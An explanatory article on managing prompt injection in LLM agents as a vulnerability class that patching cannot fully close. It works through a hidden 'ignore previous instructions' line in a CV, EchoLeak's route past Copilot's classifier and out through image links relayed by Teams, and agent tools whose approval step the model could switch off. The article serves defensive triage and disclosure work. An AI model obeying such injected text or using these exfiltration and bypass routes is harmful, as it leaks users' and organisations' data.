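# Managing security vulnerabilities that patching cannot fully close

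## How vulnerability management works and why prompt injection does not fit it

Vulnerability management is the routine by which organisations find, record, rank, fix and close security flaws in the software they run. It was developed for conventional programs, in which a flaw usually sits in identifiable code that a programmer can change. The routine works less well for language models, which take in and generate text. Many now work as agents that use tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. Language models are open to prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a model makes it act against the intent of its developer or user. Defenders can make such attacks rarer and less harmful, but nobody has yet shown how to remove the flaw itself from a general-purpose model.

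A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system that an attacker can use to break its security. A weakness is a general type of flaw, such as SQL injection, and a vulnerability is one instance of it. A patch is a software change that removes a specific vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less damaging. Putting a vulnerable server behind a firewall is a mitigation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines mitigation more broadly and includes patching. The narrower definition is more useful for prompt injection because it covers almost everything a defender can do short of switching the feature off.

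### One SQL injection bug, from discovery to closure

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's web page lets a customer look up a balance by name, and the program builds its query by pasting the typed name into a command:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

The example follows OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security. An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` into the form, and the command becomes:

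`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early, so the database processes the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the page returns everyone's balance.

Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a NIST publication, say an organisation should find out that such a bug affects its systems, plan a response, prepare and carry it out, verify it, and keep monitoring. In this case, a tester types the string, sees strangers' balances, and records the product, its version, the input and the result. If the bank's supplier sells the same software to others, the flaw also gets an identifier in CVE, the international system for publicly known vulnerabilities. An analyst scores its severity, usually with a standard formula called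 CVSS. Priority then depends on local facts, such as how many of the bank's machines run the vulnerable version and whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone think it is not feasible to do a fresh risk assessment for every new vulnerability, so they want organisations to decide their responses in advance.

The developer fixes the bug by rewriting the query with a placeholder:

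`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

Programmers call this a parameterised query. The developer defines the whole command first, including the question mark, and the program then passes in the customer's input purely as a value to compare with the names in the table. If the attacker types the same string again, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`, finds none and returns nothing. The developer did not have to anticipate that string or any other. OWASP says that with queries written this way, the database always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user types. Some parts of a query, such as table and column names, cannot take a placeholder. For those, OWASP recommends redesigning the query or checking the input against a finite list of permitted values, which a programmer can read.

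Verification is just as concrete. The tester enters the original string and gets an empty result. A reviewer searches the code for other queries that the program builds by pasting text together, and operations staff confirm that every server runs the new version. Someone then closes the ticket, and after that the bank only has to make sure nobody restores the old version from a backup.

Organisations often cannot patch a vulnerability immediately. The patch may not exist yet, the vendor may have stopped supporting the product, or a regulator may require months of testing first. The routine still works in these cases because organisations know they can wait for the patch, upgrade, or replace the product, even if this takes time. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that patching, updating and upgrading are the only responses that can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing functionality.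 So far, there is no equivalent response for prompt injection.

### Hidden text in a CV, and a mail assistant

The standard example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A recruiter's system instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the job requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may approve the CV.

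This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly and only writes something that it will later process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. Cisco also distinguishes them by channel, with indirect attacks arriving through a third party. Both kinds have occurred. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, a news account of the NCSC post, mentions attackers who extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and others who stole secrets through GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

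The potential harm from prompt injection grows with the tools a system can use. Suppose an organisation gives 1,000 staff a mail assistant that reads their incoming mail, can read their files and can send email on their behalf. If each employee receives 50 messages a day from outside, the assistant processes 50,000 outside messages a day. Nearly all of them are harmless, but a stranger can write to any of these mailboxes. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to find the salary spreadsheet and forward it to an outside address. According to David C, the impact of prompt injection in a system with tools is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In this example, an outsider could read whatever the employee can read and email anyone the employee can email.

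### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

The CV trick looks a lot like the bank bug. In both, a developer puts untrusted text next to trusted instructions, and the system acts on the untrusted text. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks the resemblance is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix.

His argument depends on how the two systems process their input. A database engine executes instructions and stores or compares data, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. A language model has no such division. It takes the text so far as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are parts of the same sequence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026)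 explains that a parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, while natural language has no grammar that would allow this. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give the recruiter's words priority, or run a detector over the document first. All of these can help, but the markers are more text in the sequence, and training changes only how probable each response is. Neither enforces the separation between instructions and data that the question mark enforces in the bank's query.

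David C instead compares prompt injection to an older problem called the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a "nearly true" episode at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code, which kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

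Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the staff who had installed it, and could not specify which authority applied to which write. He proposes using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

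The mail assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the employee's authority over files and outgoing mail but also processes text from people without that authority. The compiler is easier to repair, since a programmer can find the two places in its code where it writes a file and attach the right permission to each. When a language model produces a request to forward a spreadsheet, it computes that request from the whole sequence, including both the employee's words and the stranger's, and nothing in the output reliably identifies whose words caused it. David C therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, chiefly with ordinary software that constrains what the system can do, and accept that some residual risk will remain after all mitigations are in place.

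He also uses SQL injection as a warning about timing. These attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL but before most of them had adopted the fix. The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C says the flaw is now rare in websites, whereas OWASP still calls it very common. The contrast with prompt injection holds either way, because SQL injection survives where someone has not applied a known fix.

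### A judgement about current designs

The NCSC's claim is hedged. David C calls it "very possible" that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, "may never be totally mitigated", and later writes that there is "a good chance" of this. He puts "I'd argue" before his bluntest statement, that the risk cannot be mitigated. This is a well-reasoned expert judgement about current large language models, and it leaves open that someone will build a model with a real boundary inside it. The agency has since continued to recommend containment. In August 2026, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), it urged organisations to limit what agents can access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down.

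Two groups have since proved theorems in this area, and both results are narrower than their headline claims. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. They assume that every prompt has a danger score and define safe prompts as those scoring strictly below some threshold. If the wrapper leaves all safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave some prompts exactly at the threshold unchanged, because safe prompts come arbitrarily close to them. The wrapper therefore cannot make every output safe. The proof that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts stays unsafe after rewriting also requires the score to rise faster near the threshold than the wrapper can lower it. The proofs are computer-checked, but as Bhatt and colleagues note, they do not cover training,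 changes to the model's architecture, output filters, or a guard that simply rejects suspicious prompts.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) comes closer to the NCSC's point. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the employee or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, an observer who guesses the source from one such representation has an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Even at a distance of 0.98, the best possible guess would be wrong one time in a hundred. Since instructions and data share a vocabulary, their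 embeddings overlap and the error rate cannot be zero.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that the overlap exists deeper in the network, where the model has combined each word with its context. Second, the security property they prove unattainable requires only that decisions such as whether to use a tool depend on what the untrusted text means, never on how the attacker encodes it. A mail assistant that obeyed a malicious email in every possible encoding would satisfy that property. Their theorem also does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to systems in which outside software authorises each action.

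Changing the model itself has reduced prompt injection in experiments but not eliminated it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave each token two embeddings by applying a fixed rotation whenever the token is part of the data, so that "send" in an email has a different representation from "send" in an instruction. This suits a mail program, where the software knows in advance which text is email. The researchers fine-tuned several open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data, with no training against attacks. On one benchmark of indirect injection, the share of test cases in which the injection worked fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on average. On a harder one, it fell only from 45% to 36%. So the missing distinction between instructions and data is part of the problem. But the rotation only marks where a token came from and does not force the model to act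 on that information, whereas a database must treat a bound value as data.

### The assumptions that fail

The ordinary cycle depends on a flaw being discrete, reproducible, tied to a version, fixable by one owner and verifiably gone after the fix. The bank bug meets all of these conditions, but the mail assistant's susceptibility to injected instructions fully meets none of them.

The bank's flaw is one line of code, but no line of the assistant's code makes it follow the stranger's request. It does so through the same general ability to follow written instructions that makes it useful to the employee. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" stops only one wording, and David C warns that an attacker has infinitely many others. This also makes vulnerabilities harder to count. As Spring and colleagues explain, the CVE rules treat two flaws as separate when someone can fix each independently,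 and two malicious emails with different wordings have no such independent fixes.

Prompt injection attacks are hard to reproduce because language models usually pick their next token partly at random. A SQL injection string that exposes a bank's balances does so every time, but a malicious email may succeed one day and fail the next with nothing changed. A tester who fails to repeat a reported attack has therefore learned little. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) lists non-deterministic behaviour among the obstacles to consistent assessment, along with outputs that shift as data and algorithms change.

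Conventional security relies heavily on version numbers. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up that version's known vulnerabilities and recommend an upgrade. Spring and colleagues doubted in 2020 that simple scans would ever find flaws in machine-learning algorithms, partly because vendors rarely reveal which algorithms or models their products contain. Even if staff knew which model the mail assistant used, they could not upgrade to a version free of prompt injection, because none exists. A new model may only resist last month's malicious email. The assistant's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the mail in the inbox.

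The two cases also differ in who can fix the flaw. The bank's developer can rewrite the query without anyone else's help. Responsibility for the mail assistant is divided among the company that trained the model, the company that wrote the instructions and connected the tools, and the employer that granted access to the files. None of them can close the flaw, though the model's developer can make injected instructions less effective. The employer can remove the permission to send mail, which prevents the theft by that route but leaves the model just as easy to confuse.

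The last step is verification. For a patch, Souppaya and Scarfone define this as confirming that it is installed and has taken effect, which a computer can check. The closest equivalent to a patch for a model is usually retraining, and *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that some formal definitions of such a patch have failed to guarantee that the vulnerability is gone. Even if the retrained assistant resists a thousand known attacks in testing, a different attack could still succeed.

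Four of the five assumptions also fail for jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user gives a model to make it break its own safety rules. NIST has classed jailbreaks as a form of direct prompt injection. In a January 2024 note, *adversarial machine learning*, Willison calls this a misclassification. The distinction affects who is responsible. A jailbreak targets the rules that the model's developer trained in, so the assumption that one party owns the problem clearly holds, even if the developer cannot fully fix it.

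Adversarial examples are inputs, such as images, with small crafted changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They also fit vulnerability management poorly, but for different reasons. They are often reproducible, since a fixed image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same file, but nobody owns the flaw that causes them. The CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-handling body at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note attributing the flaw to gradient descent, the standard method of training such classifiers. Spring and colleagues point out that no vendor or standards body is responsible for gradient descent and that, as of 2020, nobody knew a secure way to train a model with it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a decade of research has made little progress on robustness.

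Conventional computing also has a few flaws that cannot be fully fixed. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of vulnerabilities in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. The industry patches particular exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder to carry out, and layers its defences. For AI flaws without a fix, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the class of attack, which stays open, separately from each specific implementation of it in a product, which a team can treat as a separate vulnerability.

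## Separating what can be fixed from what can only be reduced

A report that someone has hijacked an AI agent usually describes several failures. One is in the model, which followed text it should have treated as data, and no patch removes that weakness. The others are often in the software around the model, where a programmer can fix them. Triage, the first assessment of a reported flaw, therefore has to identify each failure separately before anyone decides how to respond.

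### The triage procedure

Suppose a tester reports that a malicious invoice made the mail assistant forward the salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The team first resends the same invoice many times, keeping the model, its instructions, its tools and the test mailbox unchanged, and counts how often the attack succeeds. If it works 10% of the time, ten retries will all fail about 35% of the time, and thirty will all fail about 4% of the time. The team should also try a few reworded versions, since an attacker would try more than one wording.

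An attack's success rate helps set the priority. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting problems, accepts a report that a third party's text can hijack an agent only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). That threshold may keep the number of reports manageable, but it is too high for a company judging its own exposure. An attacker who sends the invoice that works 10% of the time to all 1,000 employees can expect about 100 successes if each employee's assistant reads it once. The rate also describes only the model's behaviour. If the software lets the assistant email any address, the assistant has that permission even on runs in which the model ignores the invoice.

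Next, the team writes the attack down as a chain of four links:

1. **Entry:** the invoice arrived as ordinary email, and the assistant read it.
2. **Obedience:** the model followed the hidden instruction.
3. **Permission:** the assistant opened the spreadsheet with the employee's access.
4. **Exit:** the assistant sent the file to a stranger.

For each link, the team asks whether ordinary code can close it. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes between deterministic and probabilistic defences. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a model whose output varies. A probabilistic defence makes the attack less likely to work but may miss the next instance. A tester can find out which kind they have by sending the malicious request straight to the software that would carry it out, as if the model had already been fooled, and seeing whether the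 software refuses.

The easiest step of an attack to block is often the one that sends stolen data to the attacker. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, describes three bugs in an application that lets people chat with their email. In the first, the assistant's answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen text, and the browser sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image. The developer can allow images only from a short list of trusted sites. In the second, the assistant emails the stolen text, and the developer can require the user to approve every outgoing message. In the third, the assistant visits a web address containing the text. The safest fix is to forbid web requests altogether, but the developer can also limit the assistant to addresses that the user supplied. The malicious emails are nearly identical in all three cases, but each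 fix is in a different piece of code. The fixes also differ in strength, since software can guarantee that an approval request appears but not that the user reads it.

Each link that code can close becomes a normal bug, with an owner, a deadline and a pass-or-fail test. For the invoice, the obvious bug is that the assistant can email outside addresses without approval. Whether it should have access to the spreadsheet at all is a question of permission design. The team could close the entry link only by keeping outside mail from the assistant, which would make it much less useful. The team records the model's tendency to follow injected instructions as a lasting risk, along with how often it was measured to do so and references to the bugs. That record stays open after the bugs close, and the team adds the next report of an injected instruction to it.

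### EchoLeak, link by link

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. An outsider could obtain confidential data by sending one email, without the employee clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the security firm Aim Security discovered the flaws and reported them privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed them on its own servers in May and disclosed them publicly in June. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used them against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

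The text got in through Copilot's search function, which finds passages in the company's documents relevant to an employee's question and adds them to the prompt. The discoverers' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes how they wrote a long email covering common workplace topics, such as leave and onboarding, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Microsoft had trained a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by writing as if to a human colleague and never mentioning AI. A better classifier would catch more such emails, but it would still have to separate them from genuine requests between colleagues. Code can close this link only by keeping outside mail out of the prompt. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to do this in certain contexts,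 at the risk that Copilot would miss relevant messages.

Copilot then followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive information in its prompt. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directed the model to internal data. No available patch removes this behaviour, so it belongs in the risk record.

The permission was the employee's own access to company data. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. An organisation could still have limited what the attacker could steal, since Microsoft lets customers stop Copilot from summarising files with certain labels.

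Most of the fixable bugs were at the exit. Copilot could not send email, so the researchers had it put the data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had two defences against this, and both had gaps:

- **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Links in a less common format, which gives the address separately from the link text, passed through. Images in that format did too, and since a browser loads images automatically, the attack no longer needed a click.
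- **The list of permitted sites.** The browser would load images only from approved domains, which ruled out the attacker's server. One approved domain, however, hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data to the attacker.

A programmer can make the filter cover every link format that the page displays and stop the Teams service from fetching web addresses supplied by strangers. A tester can check both fixes without using a model. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and links in the overlooked format from outside content. The public CVE entry, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence and does not identify which weaknesses Microsoft fixed.

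The researchers also included an instruction in the email for Copilot not to cite it, so the employee saw no sign of where the answer came from. Ordinary code could close this gap as well. The application retrieves the emails, so it could list them itself instead of relying on the model to do so.

Researchers found similar chains in Copilot a year before this one and a year after it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier chain, and *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports the later one, which the security firm Varonis discovered. In all three, the model followed text that an attacker had written.

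| Chain | How the text got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Found February 2024 | A phishing email | A link carrying data in invisible characters, which the user had to click |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email that Copilot retrieved while answering a question | An image request relayed by a Teams service |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | A link to Copilot's search page with instructions in its address | An image request relayed by Bing, sent before the output filter ran |

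The list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing's domain. Microsoft says it looks for variants of each reported problem, yet attackers could still get data out through a second service on the same list. A more useful bug ticket after EchoLeak would have specified that no site on the list may fetch an address supplied by a stranger.

SearchLeak is weaker evidence about the model itself. Copilot's software took the attacker's text from the link and passed it to the model as the user's own query, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have followed it. Code can block this route by making the user confirm any query that arrives through a link. Taler also points out that the attack needed all three flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. This is why it's worth fixing the flaws that code can fix, even while the model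 can still confuse data with instructions. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes SearchLeak as "fully mitigated". That may well be true of the attack chain Taler reported, but it can't be true of prompt injection in Copilot generally.

### A consent bypass that a new version closed

Some reports that mention prompt injection describe conventional bugs. *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one in Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for AI agents. One tool runs Python code on the machine that hosts the agent and requires the operator's approval first. A setting named `non_interactive_mode` skips the approval step. The package also has a batch tool, which calls several other tools at once and passed this setting to them. An attacker's text could therefore lead the model to skip approval and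 run arbitrary code on the host machine.

Version 0.8.5 reads the setting only from an environment variable, which the operator sets on the host machine. The model can still include the setting in a request, but doing so no longer has any effect. This bug meets all the same conditions as the bank's SQL injection bug. It was in identifiable code, it affected every version before 0.8.5, and one owner could fix it. A tester can confirm the fix by passing the setting through the batch tool and checking that the approval request still appears.

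After the fix, a malicious document can still lead the model to propose harmful code as easily as before, and the operator has to notice it. AWS recommends that users who have not yet upgraded remove one of the two tools. It also advises against giving the Python tool to any agent that processes untrusted content.

Amazon published three related bulletins in the 25 days before this one. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) covers almost the same bypass in the tool that runs operating-system commands, where the model could directly set a parameter that turned off approval. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a web-request tool that restricted credentials to approved hosts but let the model choose the proxy that relayed the tool's traffic. In AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), the model could set the field that separated one customer's stored memories from another's.

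In each case, a security control depended on a value the model could set. Amazon fixed the command tool three weeks before it published the same kind of bypass in the Python tool, so removing the dependence from one tool did not remove it from the other. A team can search for this pattern systematically because the parameters a model can set form a finite list, unlike the possible wordings of a malicious email.

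### Vulnerability, weakness or standing condition

Practitioners disagree about what prompt injection is, and this affects how they handle reports of it. Thacker, who earns money by finding bugs, used to treat it as a vulnerability in its own right. He now thinks that in about 95% of cases it is only the delivery mechanism, and that the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do afterwards. The 95% figure is his estimate from experience and isn't based on a count.

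In the other 5%, the harm is a wrong judgement by the model. Thacker's example is a system that reads security logs and raises alerts, where an attacker who can write to the logs might get it to ignore a real intrusion. There is no outgoing channel to block, and having a person review every alert would defeat the purpose of the system. The recruiter's CV screener has a similar problem, because a wrong score is already the harm. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is a vulnerability in such cases, and that the team can only reduce the risk and accept what remains.

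In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, a reply to Thacker, Miessler (2025) argues that prompt injection is always a vulnerability. He compares the model to the Pope, whose job requires him to walk among thousands of strangers. Being close to them makes the Pope vulnerable, even though his guards accept the risk. Miessler worries that people who regard a danger as part of the job will stop looking for ways around it. He thinks calling it a vulnerability might lead them to invent a new architecture, such as one that cryptographically signs genuine instructions.

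Miessler also argues that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability and gives it the identifier CWE-89, though it has the same cause as prompt injection, a confusion of instructions with data. But CWE is a catalogue of weaknesses, and the bank's faulty query is one vulnerability of the type CWE-89 covers. By the same logic, prompt injection is a weakness and EchoLeak is a vulnerability, which is close to Thacker's position. Miessler concedes that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact.

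David C also treats prompt injection as a weakness to design around, and Microsoft largely does too. Microsoft considers an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. The company tries to build systems in which a successful injection has no such impact, and compares this to the protections that keep attackers from exploiting memory errors in conventional programs.

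In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, security researcher Bargury compares prompt injection to malware, which he regards as an inherent risk of general-purpose operating systems. Nobody reports each new piece of malware to Microsoft as a Windows vulnerability, or considers malware fixed once a detector recognises one sample. For the same reason, he wants researchers to publish working prompts and reserve private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture.

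A team that followed Miessler's view would keep an open entry in its risk record for every application that feeds untrusted text to a model, from the application's first day, and would regularly check whether a new design could remove the problem. A team that followed Thacker's would name each bug by its effect, such as "unauthorised email sending", and assign it to whoever maintains that code. A team that followed Bargury's would expect some attacks to succeed, never mark a prompt as fixed, and ask vendors how much an attacker could do with the agent.

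Thacker's approach works best for the bug queue, because it gives a developer something to repair. It does little for the log reader or the CV screener, which need the standing entry that Miessler wants. Bargury is right that blocking a prompt fixes nothing, but he overstates this when he calls prompt injections demonstrations and "not vulnerabilities to be patched". EchoLeak was a demonstration, but it also exposed two bugs that Microsoft could patch.

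### Phishing, malware and Spectre as precedents

Security teams already manage several problems that nobody has fully solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web. Defenders have closed some routes that scammers used. Mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain it names, and a hardware security key won't sign in to a counterfeit site, even if its owner thinks the site is real. But training and warnings only reduce how often people fall for a convincing story.

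The Decoder calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading and says it shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to be more careful about scams, which exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model that only its developer could repair. The objection is fair with regard to responsibility, since training staff will not make the mail assistant less confusable. It does not show that a technical fix exists, and The Decoder does not claim that one does.

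The comparison also fails on scale. An attacker can buy the same assistant and privately test emails on it until one works, which is hard to do with a particular accountant. A hijacked assistant can also get past defences against ordinary phishing. Microsoft notes that if the assistant sends colleagues a malicious link, the message will pass the usual checks for forged senders because it comes from the user's account.

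Vendors patch the individual vulnerabilities that malware exploits, and detectors reduce the remaining risk. Bargury's comparison holds for detection, since attackers can rewrite a program or a prompt to avoid recognition. But an operating system, unlike a language model, treats a file on disk as data until something runs it, and on sensitive machines an administrator can permit only a short list of approved programs. The mail assistant has no separate step at which it "runs" an email, and nobody could draw up a list of approved sentences for incoming mail.

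Spectre is the closest precedent for organising this work. A processor often reaches a branch in a program before the data that determines which path to take is available. To save time, it predicts the path and starts running it, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast local memory, and an attacker can read secrets from them by timing later operations. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) identified the vulnerable design in Intel, AMD and ARM processors, which are used in billions of devices.

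In the Google paper *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) argue that such flaws are "not processor bugs" but fundamental to the design. They found that hostile code on a web page could read all the memory of the process it ran in, and they knew of no comprehensive software fix. Google therefore stopped relying on the browser's programming language to keep secrets apart in Chrome and used separate operating-system processes instead. Defenders can treat an agent similarly, by assuming that it will fail and keeping valuable things out of its reach.

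Engineers have closed specific variants, but the class of flaw stays open. New variants have kept appearing, and each gets its own CVE identifier and its own fix. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes one remedy, an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead at a chosen fork in the code, which gives up the time that guessing would have saved. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich reported VMScape, an attack by a virtual machine on its host. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*, existing measures protected the core of the host's operating system but not the separate program that manages virtual machines. Linux developers added a step that clears the processor's stored predictions before that program resumes.

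The comparison between Spectre and prompt injection has limits. Mcilroy and colleagues could write a mathematical model of the processor and prove that one defence works within it. Engineers can also switch off the processor's guessing wherever it is dangerous and lose only speed. Nobody has an equivalent switch for a language model because, as Microsoft points out, people give a model text so that it will influence the output. Spectre attackers also usually need to run code on the victim's machine, while a prompt injection attacker only needs to send an email.

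### Two triage errors

The first error is to close the ticket after blocking one phrase. An engineer receives the report about the invoice, adds its wording to a blocklist, sends the same invoice thirty more times, sees the attack fail each time and marks the problem as fixed. This shows only that the blocklist contains that wording. Bargury says another working prompt will surface, often on the same day. Copilot's classifier was far more sophisticated than a blocklist, and the EchoLeak researchers evaded it by changing who the email seemed to be addressed to. The assistant can still email strangers without approval, and nobody is working on that because the ticket is closed.

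Retraining a model can make a vulnerability seem fixed when it has only been reduced. OpenAI's automated tester found that a planted email could make the company's browser agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office message. After an update that included a newly trained model, the agent caught the attempt and asked the user what to do. OpenAI still expects prompt injection to require years of further work, The Decoder reports.

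The opposite error is to reject every report as a known limitation. Thacker complains that some companies treat any two reports that contain the words "prompt injection" as duplicates. If the mail assistant's team did this with his three bugs, it would fix the image loading and dismiss the other two reports. The assistant could then still email stolen text or send it to a web address. If Amazon had dismissed the Strands report because models are always open to injection, an attacker's text could still turn off the approval step.

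A team can reasonably turn down some reports. Microsoft, for instance, does not count extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability. But the team should check all four links before deciding, because a report that adds nothing new about the model may still be the first to reveal an unguarded exit.

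## Recording, scoring and disclosing a finding

After triaging the malicious invoice, the mail assistant's team has several bugs it can fix in code and one lasting risk it can't. The team has to decide what to publish, how to rate its severity and whom to tell. The public systems are designed for findings that have a product, a version and preferably a fix, so they handle the bugs fairly well but the lasting risk badly.

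### What the CVE rules require

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE identifiers, and many are vendors that do so for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to name at least one product that is or may be affected, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to a public source other than the record itself. A record should also list the fixed versions, but this isn't mandatory.

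A record of the invoice finding might say that every version of the assistant up to a certain date can email outside addresses without the user's approval. It would not need to quote the invoice. The rules count flaws separately if they can be fixed separately, so a second malicious email that exploits the same gap needs no new record, but a leak through image loading needs its own. An authority that can't tell whether two flaws can be fixed separately should assign them a single record.

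The rules advise against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available. So if the company built the assistant for its own staff, the finding belongs in an internal register, which can use the same fields.

Authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and update the record if one appears. They may not refuse an identifier solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. If every affected product is a fully hosted service, the record must be tagged to show this. Customers often cannot see version numbers for hosted products, so Amazon's record for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted coding tool, gives a date range instead, 18 May to 30 October 2026. Customers have nothing to install, but they can use the dates to decide which logs to check.

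Vendors are less keen on such records. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, but doesn't assign them for problems on its own servers. Under the CVE rules, however, if a vendor announces in advance that it won't assign an identifier, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that oversees the authorities that assign identifiers must decide whether a publicly disclosed flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that organisation must have another authority assign the identifier.

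Model behaviour is the hardest case. A flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Getting past a detection technique that is "inherently imperfect" normally does not qualify, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or implemented wrongly. Under this rule, the EchoLeak researchers' method of writing as if to a human colleague would not receive a CVE, but the link filter that missed a whole link format would.

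Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because of something they use. If there is a secure way to use it, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. For language models, the result depends on what counts as secure use. If an approval step is enough, each application without one gets its own identifier. If no use of a model on untrusted text is secure, one identifier would cover thousands of applications without showing their developers anything specific to repair.

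Practice follows the first reading. The CVE Program's AI working group formed in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group told the programme's governing board (CVE Board, 2025) that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that a CVE for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, and that the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it.

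### CWE-1427 and the cases that get a CVE

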